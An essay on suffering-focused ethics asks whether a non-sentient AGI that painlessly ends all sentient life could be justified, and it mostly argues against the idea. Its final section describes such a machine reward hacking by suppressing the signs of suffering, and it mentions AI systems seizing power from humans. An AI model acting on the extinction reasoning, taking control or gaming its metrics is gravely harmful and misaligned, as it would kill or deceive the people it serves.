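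A non-sentient superintelligence complicates that example, because it could carry on the research after we were gone. Someone who thinks our business would still be unfinished must care who completes it, or whether anyone is there to understand the result. The word "humanity" raises the same problem. Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Torres points out that by this definition a machine could kill every human being without causing human extinction. If what matters is that someone enjoys being alive, a machine that feels nothing would not preserve that.

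The objection that the machine would prevent good lives either contradicts premise 3 of the case for the machine, which says that those who never exist miss out on nothing, or implies that their absence can be bad without being bad for them. The objection doesn't work against someone who accepts premise 1, because if no amount of happiness outweighs the worst suffering, adding more happy people makes no difference. The objection from rights avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much good the future contains.

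### Whether an empty world is a tragedy

In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Magnus Vinding says he once believed that a world without sentience would be tragic. As a classical utilitarian, he reasoned that death is bad and means less sentient life. Failing to create a happy person also means less sentient life, so he concluded that it must be as bad as letting a happy person die. He now thinks he had tricked himself. In his view, death is bad because it involves suffering and frustrates what the dying person wanted, and neither applies to someone who is never created.

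He adds that sentience stops every night when we fall asleep, and nobody mourns it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we expect to wake up and would mind a great deal if we weren't going to. His main point, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that we can explain why death is bad by referring to the person who dies, and this explanation doesn't apply to people who never exist.

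If death frustrates preferences, an AGI that painlessly killed everyone would frustrate billions of them. On Vinding's account, an empty world is untroubling only if nobody has to die against their will to bring it about. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can't object to the killing on these grounds, because a preference that is frustrated without anyone noticing causes no bad experience.

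Vinding (2022) tests whether extinction is bad when it harms nobody by imagining a world where everyone strongly prefers not to have children. Robots that feel nothing look after them in old age. They know that humanity will end with them, and they consider this the best outcome. Vinding finds it hard to say what would be bad about it. He then asks whether consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would press a button that forced these people to have children, if that were the only way to create a vast happy population. Pressing it would override the wishes of everyone alive. But if consequentialists refuse, Vinding argues, they can't think that creating happy people is very important, because they are letting one generation's wishes outweigh the creation of countless happy generations.

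Vinding's example is a problem for classical utilitarians, but less of one for people who believe in rights. They can think that a happy future would be enormously valuable and still refuse to force anyone to produce it, just as they refuse to let a surgeon kill one patient to save five. Vinding also wants the example to remove the influence of frustrated preferences, but he makes everyone in it prefer extinction, so our respect for what people want favors his conclusion. A fairer test would make them indifferent, and some readers might then feel that something valuable was being lost for no reason.

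Teo Ajantaival asks whether we would create the world that we are reluctant to end. People tend to favour whatever already exists, and they judge causing harm more harshly than allowing equal harm. To correct for this, he imagines a chooser outside the world who can either create it exactly as it would be from this moment on or leave nothing there. Anyone who would hesitate to create a world full of torture victims should ask why they feel so sure that ending one would be worse.

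He accepts the kind of implication Hurka called absurd, that one slight discomfort makes an otherwise blissful world worse than an empty one. But he argues that theories on which happiness can make up for suffering have worse implications. If everyone lived forever in perfect contentment but without intense pleasure, these theories would imply that it would be better to replace this with a long enough age of bliss that ended in a vast hell.

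But under Ajantaival's test, ending a world and declining to create one are morally the same whenever the results are the same. An opponent who believes in rights denies this, since killing people wrongs them and declining to create people wrongs nobody. Ajantaival deliberately sets such views aside and allows that they could count premature death or violated rights as bad in themselves. In Torres's terms, the test concerns only being extinct, not going extinct. Ajantaival strongly opposes causing extinction in practice, even by painless killing, but his reasons are consequentialist. He argues that norms against violence help to prevent suffering and that eroding them would make the worst futures more likely.

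The remaining dispute is over whether anything in life is good in itself or only relieves something bad. Knutsson, who takes the more extreme position, reports that even at the high points of his life he has mainly felt relief, and that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral. He thinks people who say they have may just be using a different label for the same kind of experience. If he is right, the empty world lacks nothing, and it can be the best possible world without being good. Most people will disagree based on their own experience, and Knutsson admits that he is unsure what more anyone could say to settle the dispute.

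### Happy lives that swallow bad ones

If adding happy people doesn't make the world better, it seems hard to avoid concluding that extinction would be better than continuing. Any long future will contain some miserable lives, and if those count against it while the happy lives count for nothing, the total can only be bad. The philosopher Nils Holtug drew this conclusion in 2004, using a case in which the present generation would be equally happy with or without children. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) argues that the conclusion doesn't follow.

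Holtug discusses the Asymmetry, the view that adding a life that isn't worth living makes an outcome worse in one respect, but adding a life well worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Here "neither better nor worse" can't mean "exactly as good". Suppose one person exists with a welfare of 5. If adding a second person at 5 left the world exactly as good, and adding her at 6 did too, then the two larger worlds would be equally good. But she is better off in the world where she has 6, and nobody is worse off, so that world must be better.

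Mogensen therefore follows John Broome in treating the larger and smaller populations as incommensurate, which means that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either. Broome noticed that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can swallow up bad things. Three possible worlds show how:

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (nobody has children) | 5 | never exists | never exists |
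| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

1. C is better than B, because the third person's gain of 4 is larger than the second person's loss of 2.
2. A is not better than B, because B only adds lives worth living.
3. If A were better than C, it would also have to be better than B, which contradicts step 2.
4. So A is not better than C, even though C contains a life that isn't worth living.

Holtug assumed that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. People who accept the Asymmetry have good reason to reject that assumption.

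Mogensen thinks that Benatar makes the same mistake about a single life. Suppose Davina's life would have two periods, with a welfare of 5 in one and −1 in the other. Benatar's asymmetry treats the happiness as neutral, so he concludes that never existing would be better for her. But he also says that a life without suffering, such as one with a welfare of 1 in both periods, would be no worse than never existing. The life of 5 and −1 is surely better for Davina than the life of 1 and 1. So if never existing were better for her than the life of 5 and −1, it would also be better than the life of 1 and 1, which Benatar denies.

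Mogensen's result gives only limited protection against extinction. If A is not better than C, it doesn't follow that C is better than A, so he removes a reason to want extinction without giving a reason to avoid it. The happy lives must also be good enough to make up for the bad ones. If the second person's welfare were −5 and the third person's only 1, C would no longer be better than B and the proof would fail at step 1. Most importantly for the machine, step 1 allows one person's happiness to compensate for another's misery. Someone who thinks that nothing outweighs torture will reject that step whenever the second person is a torture victim. Mogensen's proof undermines the argument for extinction that relies on premise 3, but not the one that relies on premise 1.

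### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Knutsson replies to R. N. Smart's world-exploder objection by showing that classical utilitarianism, too, can require killing everyone. In the example, a hundred people each have ten units of happiness and half a unit of suffering ahead of them. Someone can kill them painlessly and use the resources they would have consumed to support two hundred new beings, each with ten units of happiness and two of suffering.

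| Act | Future happiness | Future suffering | Classical score (higher is better) | Negative score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create the new beings | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 400 |

A classical utilitarian has to kill and replace the hundred people, which a negative utilitarian would consider the worst of the three acts. Even a small improvement would be enough, such as replacements with a total score of 951. Knutsson also describes a paradise without suffering. If someone could painlessly replace its inhabitants with slightly happier ones, a classical utilitarian would have to do it. A negative utilitarian would have no reason to kill anyone there, but also no reason not to if nobody suffered as a result.

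We could create the new beings and leave the old ones alone, which would score higher than anything in the table. Killing is therefore the best option only if both groups need the same resources. Bostrom discusses a case in which they do, which Häggström (2021) describes in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. If pleasure and pain are all that matter morally, and a superintelligence knows this and acts on it, it would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the superintelligence would kill us all and use our atoms to make hedonium.

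Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine would use almost all of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, to produce pleasure, but leave us the Milky Way. A strict classical utilitarian would still have to refuse this compromise if converting our galaxy too would produce more happiness than we could.

One way classical utilitarians can soften the conclusion is to make the replacement sound attractive. Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of a future in which humans step aside for wiser and happier successors, until every light in the night sky is a blissful robot. He may have a peaceful and gradual change in mind. Knutsson answers that a negative utilitarian can describe the horrors that extinction would prevent. He also thinks that killing to prevent something terrible is easier to justify than killing to add happiness. For example, a vet may put down an animal in agony,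 and a police officer may shoot someone who is about to commit murder.

Those examples do little to justify what the machine would do. Death is a mercy for the vet's patient, and the officer's target is threatening someone. Most of the people the machine would kill are neither in agony nor attacking anyone. Knutsson may be right that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create pleasure, but it could still be terribly wrong.

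Another defence is that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. Knutsson finds practical considerations on both sides for both classical and negative utilitarianism, and sees no clear advantage for the classical theory. A utilitarian might also say that people get better results by following firm rules against killing than by calculating each time. But negative utilitarians can say this too, and both theories still imply that killing everyone would be right if it had the best results, whatever rules people had learned. A utilitarian might even want a president or dictator to be prepared to break the rules in that case.

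Knutsson concludes that the world destruction argument is not a reason to choose classical over negative utilitarianism. He is comparing how vulnerable the two theories are, and doesn't offer this as a defence of killing everyone. Someone who finds the implications of both theories monstrous can reject both. The outcomes also differ, since the replacement leaves two hundred happy beings and Smart's explosion leaves nobody. Anyone who believes that good lives have value can consider the killing equally wrong in both cases and still think the explosion leaves a worse world.

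### Theories that forbid the button

Some suffering reducers have changed the theory instead. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, keeps the idea that only bad things count but changes what is bad. On his view there are two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to direct one's own life, and frustrating the need for self-direction is as bad as frustrating the need not to suffer. His procedure for finding out who owes what to whom runs roughly like this:

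1. Does something frustrate one of a person's fundamental needs?
2. Does the person freely accept it? If so, nobody has a duty to intervene.
3. If not, can the person deal with it alone? If so, it would be prudent to, but again nobody else has a duty.
4. If the person needs help, would helping frustrate anyone else's fundamental needs? If not, others have a duty to help.
5. If it would, the case is a conflict, and people have to "defer" it to a wider ethical enquiry instead of adding up the frustrations on each side.

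Häyry applies this to a "Big Red Button" that would make humanity disappear at once. Continuing to exist will frustrate many needs, but humanity as a whole accepts that, so the analysis stops at the second question and nobody has a duty to press the button. If everybody freely agreed to die out, doing so would be rational but not a duty. He is less certain about animals. They don't make considered choices about living or dying, but they generally try to stay alive, and he thinks humans should err on the side of caution and not make them extinct.

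Häyry's ruling on the button depends on letting humanity accept suffering as a group, even though its future members haven't accepted anything. In discussing parenthood, he counts the needs of possible children and finds a strong, though not final, duty not to have any. If those needs count there, they ought to count when humanity decides to continue, because continuing means having children. The button would then involve a conflict between people who want to live and people who will come into existence and suffer if it isn't pressed. Under his rules, such a conflict calls for deferring the decision rather than prohibiting the button, and he leaves open what the further enquiry would involve.

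If Häyry added up pain and thwarted autonomy across people, the total would probably count against his position, because he says both will increase the longer humanity lasts. Counting autonomy as a second need therefore doesn't protect anyone if the aim is still to minimise the total. The protection comes from his refusal to trade one person's needs against another's, which he describes as a side constraint taken from outside utilitarianism.

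A pluralist can give priority to the worst suffering while holding that nobody may kill innocent people to reduce it. Whether a pluralist theory forbids such killing depends on which other principles it includes. Knutsson imagines someone who combines classical utilitarianism with a belief in beauty and the virtue of courage. This theory is also pluralist, but it would still require that person to destroy the world if they could do so courageously and replace it with a happier and more beautiful one.

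Whether these revisions work depends on which kind of extinction we have in mind.

| View | A painless killing without consent | Preventing all births without consent | Dying out by everyone's free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative utilitarianism | Required, if nothing else would leave less suffering | Required on the same condition | Required on the same condition |
| Häyry's theory | No duty to do it, but only if humanity can accept future suffering as a group | Deferred | Rational, but not a duty |
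| Priority for suffering, with a ban on killing | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Allowed |
| Priority for suffering, with a ban on killing and on coercion | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Preventing births is the hardest case for Häyry. His theory gives would-be parents no right to have children, so he can't object that a machine that stopped them would violate that right. He says he would only try to persuade people, never compel them, but this commitment comes more from John Stuart Mill's liberalism than from the procedure. A pluralist who forbids only killing has the same problem and needs a further principle about what may be done to people's bodies without their agreement.

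None of these theories implies that a peaceful extinction everyone wants would be wrong. Häyry and many pluralists would see that as a strength, since they object to forcing extinction on people. Someone who agrees with Sidgwick would see it as a failure and would have to add the value of future good lives to the theory, which would then imply that people who don't want children are doing something terrible.

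Many people who believe in a ban on killing also think it has exceptions when the stakes are high enough, so that it might be right to kill one innocent person to save a million. They then have to say how much suffering would justify an exception. An advocate of the machine can argue that the torture the future may contain is far above any sensible threshold, so whether using the machine is justified would depend on an estimate of how much suffering it would prevent. People who believe the ban is absolute avoid this argument, but they must accept that they would not kill one person however much agony it would prevent.

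## The view that suffering reducers should keep control over the future

Anyone who thinks high enough stakes could justify the killing needs to estimate how much suffering the machine would prevent. Many people who prioritize reducing suffering expect that estimate to count against the killing, and think they can do more good by staying alive and influencing the future.

In *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, Vinding (2015) addresses this argument to negative utilitarians in particular and says they should not aim for extinction. He writes that humanity must "engage with the world, not opt out of it" if it is to minimise suffering.

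In this debate, control over the future means that agents who care about suffering continue to be able to influence what happens. Survival alone is not enough, because humanity could last another million years without anyone who cared about suffering influencing any important decisions.

### An argument in three steps

The case for keeping control is instrumental, which means that it values influence only for what people can do with it. It runs like this:

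1. Most of the suffering at stake may lie in the future, much of it beyond Earth.
2. Only agents who still exist and have influence can prevent it.
3. Nobody can reverse extinction, whereas waiting leaves other choices open.

For the first step, *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) relies on the enormous populations that could one day live beyond Earth. Vinding asks us to imagine 10^32 people, of whom 99.999999 per cent are extremely happy. The other 10^24 would have lives full of extreme suffering, and that is far more people than could ever fit on Earth. He also suspects that this picture is too optimistic, because Daniel Deudney and Torres have argued that civilisations spread across space would live in constant fear of one another and often be at war.

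Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, compares two possible futures and gives each a 10 per cent chance. In "business as usual", Earth goes on as it is, with its poverty, disease and factory farms. In "astronomical suffering", people or their successors settle space and a vast population lives in misery. Gloor argues that turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent less suffering than making the astronomical future one percentage point less likely.

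If, for illustration, business as usual contains 1 unit of suffering and the astronomical future contains a million, the paradise project prevents 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units in expectation, while lowering the chance of the astronomical future by one percentage point prevents 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The result would be different if the astronomical future were almost impossible, but Gloor thinks it is likely enough to worry about. Competition, hatred of outsiders, indifference, war and sadism have all caused suffering on a large scale before, and better technology could spread their effects further. Any one route to disaster may be improbable, but there are many, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen.

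The second step is harder to defend. An advocate of the machine can point out that it could still guard against future suffering after everyone else had gone. More seriously, the survivors who could prevent future suffering are also the ones most likely to cause it. Gloor separates s-risks "by action", where human activity creates the suffering, from s-risks "by omission", where people fail to relieve suffering that would have existed anyway. He considers the first kind more plausible because the observable universe looks empty. If he is right, our disappearance would remove most of the danger.

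In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) give more weight to the suffering that humanity could not relieve if it went extinct. They suggest that the universe may already contain beings or things that matter morally, and that our descendants might be able to help them. Other colonisers might also take our place. These possibilities affect how much suffering we would be unable to relieve, and nobody knows how likely they are.

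The second step can't support the argument by itself, because if most future suffering would come from our descendants, a machine that worked perfectly would prevent it by making sure we had no descendants. The case for keeping control then depends on the third step and on the chance that the machine would not work perfectly.

### What waiting keeps open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Option value* traces the term to economics, where B. A. Weisbrod's original version applied only to people who dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher, among others, developed a version without this condition. Someone who will learn something useful tomorrow can gain by delaying an irreversible decision until then, however they feel about risk.

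Extinction is about as irreversible as a decision can be, while a society that decides against it can reconsider later. In the meantime, people might find out whether insects suffer, whether medicine can prevent the worst pain, and whether anyone could build a non-sentient AGI safely. They might also change their minds about ethics.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to estimate the value of this freedom in the case of space colonisation, which later generations could decline to pursue if it looked likely to go badly. Those generations would decide better than we could only if they had better values, understood the consequences better, or were more willing and able to act on moral reasons. To hold back from colonising, they would need to meet a high standard in all three respects. They would also need to coordinate extremely well, because a single group that wanted to leave could start colonising.

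In their model, the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and the option value is 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, the option value would be about 0.22 if our descendants always decided correctly. The estimate is roughly a third of that, which is worth having but modest.

Waiting also does harm, because people and animals go on suffering in the meantime and some options disappear. Once settlers have left for distant stars, nobody can call them back, and a machine that could have reached every sentient being in one century might not be able to in the next. An advocate can therefore argue that delay is irreversible too, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks waiting is automatically safe. But if people wait too long, they are at least still there to work on the problem, even though it has become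 harder.

### Oliver, Eleanor and the opera

Someone who already believes that life should end may be too quick to conclude that ending it is also the best way to reduce suffering. Vinding (2021), in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, illustrates this with an example from an essay by Lewis. Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, Oliver replies that it happens to be best for that too. Lewis calls this "suspicious convergence". The same action could be the best way to achieve two different aims, but that would be surprising, so anyone who claims it needs good evidence.

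Vinding questions campaigning against human births, which some antinatalists regard as the obvious way to reduce suffering. He asks what one more person's effort would add to what others are already doing. He thinks Benatar's accounting is one-sided, because Benatar counts the animals that suffer when people destroy their habitat but leaves out the animals that would otherwise have been born there and suffered. One fewer human birth might mean more wild animals and more suffering overall. Vinding says this is far from a complete analysis, but enough to make the benefits of the campaign doubtful.

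He also advises giving more attention to futures that go terribly wrong than to those with relatively little suffering. People could do many things to make the terrible futures less likely, so it would be very surprising if something as simple as promoting antinatalism or veganism were the best of them. He suggests that antinatalists might do better to make their case for wild animals, among which suffering and early death are overwhelmingly common. This would at least be less likely to increase animal suffering in the near term.

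Oliver can't point to any special connection between the opera and human welfare, but an advocate of the machine can reply that a world without sentient beings contains no suffering by definition. However, this is true only of an extinction that has already succeeded. A person can only promote the project, fund it or attempt it, and the connection between those activities and less suffering is as uncertain as any other.

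Marginal thinking also favours aims that people can partly achieve. Someone who spends ten years on reducing s-risks may make one of them slightly less likely, which is valuable even if the work is never finished. If they spent those years on a plan to end all sentient life and didn't finish it, they might achieve nothing, because partial extinction wouldn't bring a proportional share of the benefit. They might even turn people against anyone who talks about suffering.

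But Vinding's warning also applies to his own side. People who enjoy being alive and want to be on good terms with their neighbours have reason to hope that the best way to reduce suffering is to stay alive, do research and cooperate. That convergence is suspicious and needs evidence of its own. The three-step argument provides some, though its second step is weak.

### Abolishing suffering and keeping life

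The British philosopher David Pearce has argued for thirty years that biotechnology could eliminate suffering from all sentient life, an ambitious alternative to extinction. He looks back on this "abolitionist project" in an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025). Pearce thinks that life without pain should one day be as uncontroversial as surgery without pain.

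Pearce's plan starts from the fact that some people are naturally much happier than others. He mentions Jo Cameron, a woman with an unusually high hedonic set-point, the mood level a person tends to return to. Pearce wants scientists to study people like her, including any hidden drawbacks of being so happy, and to make similar genetic traits available to everyone. People would still have better and worse moments, but even the worst would feel good. A drop from great happiness to ordinary happiness would signal that something was wrong, as pain does now. Pearce calls this a life of "information-sensitive gradients of bliss".

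Prospective parents would choose genes for happier children, and cultured meat would eventually put factory farms out of business. For wild animals, he hopes to use gene drives, which make a chosen gene spread through a population even when it would normally die out. He expects suffering to end first in humans, then in large land animals, then in small ones, and finally in the sea, where a marine invertebrate might have the last unpleasant experience on Earth a few centuries from now. But gene drives could reverse this order, because they would work fastest in small creatures that breed quickly.

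Pearce wants superhuman bliss even though, as a negative utilitarian, he values it only as a way of preventing something bad. He explains that boredom, disappointment and even a faint regret that life isn't better are forms of suffering, and that removing every trace of them would require a life that was wonderful by our standards.

Pearce also believes it would have been better if life as we know it had never existed. He opposes plans to destroy the world mainly because he thinks none could work, since the world "has no OFF switch". He admits killing everything would be easier than rewriting the genes of the whole biosphere. He also says that, sadly, he thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky is wrong to predict that AI will soon wipe out all life. So a non-sentient AGI that could end all suffering painlessly would remove his main objection. His programme offers an alternative for people who think extinction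 is impossible or wrong, but it doesn't show that extinction is either.

He acknowledges the practical difficulties. The old genes will persist unless all parents agree to edit their children's genes. Reproductive gene editing stalled after a scandal in China over the first edited babies, cultured meat has been slow to reach shops, and factory farming is still spreading. It is also unclear when, if ever, people would agree to redesign nature. He expects several more centuries of suffering, during which each generation would have to support the programme.

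Many people who would welcome relief from depression would reject the rest of Pearce's plan. He says that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", and he foresees opponents who refuse to change because they think it unnatural. Phasing out involuntary suffering is much easier to defend than deciding that human beings as we know them have no place in the future. It also doesn't require that decision, so a suffering reducer could support medical treatment for suffering without accepting the rest of the plan.

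The programme may also miss the suffering that matters most. Pearce thinks ordinary digital computers can never have a unified mind, so no AI running on them could suffer. He concedes that if he is wrong, the abolitionist project "would be transformed". An s-risk could involve enormous numbers of digital minds, and changing the genes of animals would do nothing for them. By Gloor's reasoning, suffering reducers should worry about such futures before they work on a paradise. Pearce could reply that beings incapable of suffering can't become victims of a later disaster, and he wants several genetic safeguards to keep the capacity from ever returning. That would protect the creatures his programme reached, at least for as long as the safeguards lasted.

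### The two paths in invented numbers

A simple calculation shows what someone would have to believe to prefer one path to the other. The numbers are invented, and the units of suffering are arbitrary.

Suppose somebody attempts to end sentient life with a machine. Let f be the chance that the machine misfires, R the suffering that remains out of its reach even if it works, and H the suffering that follows a misfire. The expected suffering from the attempt is

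(1 − f)R + fH

Now suppose that people who care about suffering keep their influence instead. Let q be the chance that control is used well, L the suffering that remains if it is, and W the suffering if it isn't. The expected suffering from keeping control is

qL + (1 − q)W

In a hypothetical case, a successful extinction leaves half as much suffering as a good future with people in it (R = 10, L = 20), and a misfire is twice as bad as a future in which control goes wrong (H = 10,000, W = 5,000). With a 10 per cent chance of misfire, the expected suffering from attempting extinction is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009. The expected suffering from keeping control is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 518 if q is 0.9, but 1,514 if q is 0.7.

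| What we assume | Attempt | Control | Less expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.1, q = 0.9 | 1,009 | 518 | Control |
| f = 0.1, q = 0.7 | 1,009 | 1,514 | Attempt |
| f = 0.01, q = 0.9 | 110 | 518 | Attempt |
| f = 0.1, q = 0.7, W reduced to 3,000 | 1,009 | 914 | Control |

The two paths are equal when 20q + 5,000(1 − q) = 1,009, which gives a q of about 0.80. Anyone who accepts the other numbers should prefer control if they think it has more than about an 80% chance of being used well, and the attempt if they think the chance is lower.

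Nearly all the expected suffering comes from the two disasters. If nothing could go wrong on either path, the attempt would leave 10 units of suffering and keeping control would leave 20, so the attempt would be better. In the hypothetical question about an empty world, f is zero, but the practical dispute is mostly about f.

The formula measures only suffering, so it doesn't answer the objection from rights. It also assumes that we can estimate chances like f and q. In this example, someone who can't say whether q is nearer 0.7 or 0.9 doesn't know which path leaves less suffering.

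### If the wrong people hold control

The most serious objection to keeping control is that whoever makes the important decisions in a hundred or a thousand years may not care about suffering, and by then their values may be impossible to change.

One common reason given for preventing human extinction is that our descendants can always shut everything down later if the future turns out badly. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects several writers who object that people in a terrible future are unlikely to be able or willing to stop and reflect, agree that things have gone wrong, and shut everything down. If they could do all that, their world probably wouldn't have become so terrible.

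In a guide to reducing s-risks that the post quotes, Anthony DiGiovanni describes two ways in which people with humane values could permanently lose control of the future. Settlers might spread through space before humanity had thought carefully about its values, and the distances between them would then make agreement very hard. Or AI systems might take power from humans. Humanity or its creations would survive in both cases, but people who cared about suffering could no longer change the outcome.

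Gloor similarly argues that the freedom to change course is available in the futures where it is least needed. If thoughtful and compassionate people are in charge, they will already have prevented most of the worst outcomes.

The ability to reconsider later, or option value, mainly improves the futures in which people use control well, so it lowers L. In the invented example, halving L from 20 to 10 when q is 0.7 reduces the expected suffering only from 1,514 to 1,507. Almost all of the expected suffering comes from W, which option value does little to reduce.

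A future that humans controlled and thought about carefully might still be dreadful by a suffering reducer's standards. A commenter on the post notes that people might accept enormous s-risks for the sake of enormous happiness, insist on harsh punishment, or value free will above preventing harm. He compares this to a machine whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and which first reflects for a long time on whether they should be green or blue. Option value is most reassuring to a suffering reducer who will personally make the later choice, and even that person might become selfish or lose their ideals. Humanity as a whole may choose the opposite of what a suffering reducer would.

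These are strong reasons not to treat human survival as a substitute for reducing s-risks. Gloor thinks preventing extinction is unlikely to be a good priority for people mainly concerned with suffering, though he gives option value some weight. Even after long reflection, some risk would remain for careful people to reduce, and they might discover that s-risks by omission matter more than they seem to today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think the option value is modest, and they favour preventing extinction largely for other reasons.

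The objection gives less support to the machine than it seems to. The objection is that whoever is in charge later may not choose well, but an attempt to end all suffering also depends on someone choosing well. A society careless or cruel enough to misuse its control is a poor place to build a machine that must work the first time, so a low q will often come with a high f. If q is 0.7 but f is 0.2, the attempt gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,008, which is worse than the 1,514 from keeping control.

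An advocate might answer that a small group of careful and compassionate builders could succeed even if the rest of society remained indifferent. That is possible, and f might be lower for such a group than the general state of the world suggests. But the group would also be unusually capable of reducing suffering, and using the machine would remove from the world some of the people most likely to prevent an s-risk.

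### Nobody has to choose between only two paths

People can also work to change q and W, which the objection treats as facts we can only guess at. In the example with q at 0.7, control becomes the better path if people raise q to just above 0.80 or bring W down from 5,000 to about 3,300. They could lower W by making the worst futures less bad, even if they had no effect on who was in charge.

Gloor suggests that people can improve society's values and decision-making, as well as work directly on AI safety. He thinks efforts to make advanced AI do what its developers intend are probably good from a suffering-focused point of view, particularly with certain precautions. Vinding devotes separate chapters to promoting concern for suffering, widening the range of beings people care about, Pearce's programme and s-risks. None of this work requires anyone to guarantee that the future goes well.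 Small improvements count, because each percentage point added to q in the example removes about 50 units of expected suffering.

An advocate of the machine can use the same arithmetic. Lowering f by one percentage point removes about 100 units from the attempt, twice as much as raising q by one point, so perhaps suffering reducers should try to make the machine more reliable. But they can do that only while they still exist and have some influence. Someone who thinks f is too high today and hopes to lower it therefore has a reason to keep control for now, which is also what the other side recommends.

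Nobody has had to choose between launching a finished machine and handing the future to its critics. A researcher can study s-risks, a doctor can treat severe pain, and an activist can campaign for better treatment of farmed animals. Someone can also decline to work on preventing extinction without doing anything to cause it. Many of these choices would slightly improve q or W without changing f.

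Critics may still wonder whether a few people with unusual priorities can have any effect on a future that large. Vinding replies that even a tiny effect could matter because the future population could be so large. If a hundred-dollar donation could prevent even one part in 10^24 of that population's extreme suffering, it might spare someone a whole lifetime of it. He says it is unclear whether any donation could do this, but that the idea isn't far-fetched.

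That argument requires caution, because multiplying a tiny effect by an enormous population can make almost any project look worthwhile, including the machine. A donation that might reduce future suffering by one part in 10^24 might also increase it by the same amount. The case for control is stronger when it relies on work that people can check for benefit or harm, such as by testing whether a policy reduces cruelty or an AI system follows its instructions. People can then stop the work if they find it is making things worse.

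## Whether such a machine could be specified and trusted

The result of the invented comparison between the two paths depended heavily on the chance that the machine would misfire. A realistic estimate of that chance would depend on the details of the design. The builders would have only one attempt to state the goal exactly, make sure the machine felt nothing, and stop it from creating new sufferers as it worked.

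### Writing suffering down as a goal

A person can understand the instruction "end suffering", but an optimiser needs a quantity to minimise. The obvious choice is a weighted sum over every being that can suffer:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is how much the first being will suffer from now on, w₁ is the weight given to its suffering, and n is the number of beings. The machine would estimate S for each possible action and pick the one with the lowest expected S. Someone still has to decide which beings to include, what the weights are and how to measure s.

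Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a US National Research Council committee that considered at least all vertebrates capable of feeling pain. It is harder to tell whether insects and computer programs can suffer. If the machine's list of beings that can suffer omitted one, the machine would in effect give that being zero weight and have no reason to spare it any suffering.

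The weights matter even for animals that nearly everyone would include. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, according to rough figures on Reducing Suffering, the website of Brian Tomasik, who writes about s-risks. If weight is proportional to the number of neurons, a cow counts for about one twenty-eighth of a person. Suppose the machine can spare either 50 people or 1,000 cows an hour of the same pain. At that weight, the cows count as about 36 people, so the machine helps the people. If a cow counts for one tenth of a person, the cows count as 100 people and the machine helps the cows instead. Tomasik notes that many animal advocates value a cow at more than one twenty-eighth of a human, and no experiment could show that they are wrong.

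Comparing intensities is at least as difficult. If an hour of torture scores a million and an hour of mild discomfort scores one, then an hour of mild discomfort for each of a little over a million people outweighs the torture. Anyone who accepts Mogensen's first claim, that enough tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones, has to reject a simple sum. They would need separate totals for torture and for everything milder, and the machine would use the second total only to break ties in the first. But ties would almost never occur, because the effects of actions are uncertain. If one action made a single case of torture a trillionth less likely and another cured every migraine on Earth, the machine would have to choose the first.

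Gloor objects that the builders in the BAAN scenario determine much of the answer when they decide what they mean by "ethics". The same objection applies to each of these numbers.

### Removing the signs and leaving the suffering

No instrument measures s directly. People can report how they feel, but the result depends on what the machine asks them. Sotala and Gloor discuss a study of people in the slums of Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than outsiders might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son and was glad of her marriage. The study mainly measured satisfaction with life, which is different from the absence of bad feelings. A machine that counted only this woman's satisfaction could miss her grief.

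The machine also could not safely rely on people's predictions about their own suffering. In another study that Sotala and Gloor cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, and people who live with them may judge differently. Animals cannot answer questions, so the machine would have to infer their suffering from behaviour, hormones and brain activity.

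Each of these signs can come apart from the suffering it is supposed to indicate. A surgical patient who receives a muscle relaxant but too little anaesthetic may lie perfectly still and feel everything. A machine that minimised the signs would have a reason to separate them from the suffering deliberately, whenever this was easier than relieving it. Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking. In an invented example, the machine has three options:

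| Option | Actual suffering | Suffering the machine measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Treat the causes | 20 | 20 |
| Suppress the signs | 100 | 0 |

A machine scored on signs of suffering would suppress those signs and record a perfect result. Adding more measurements would make this harder, but a superintelligence would be unusually good at finding a way to satisfy them all without helping anyone.

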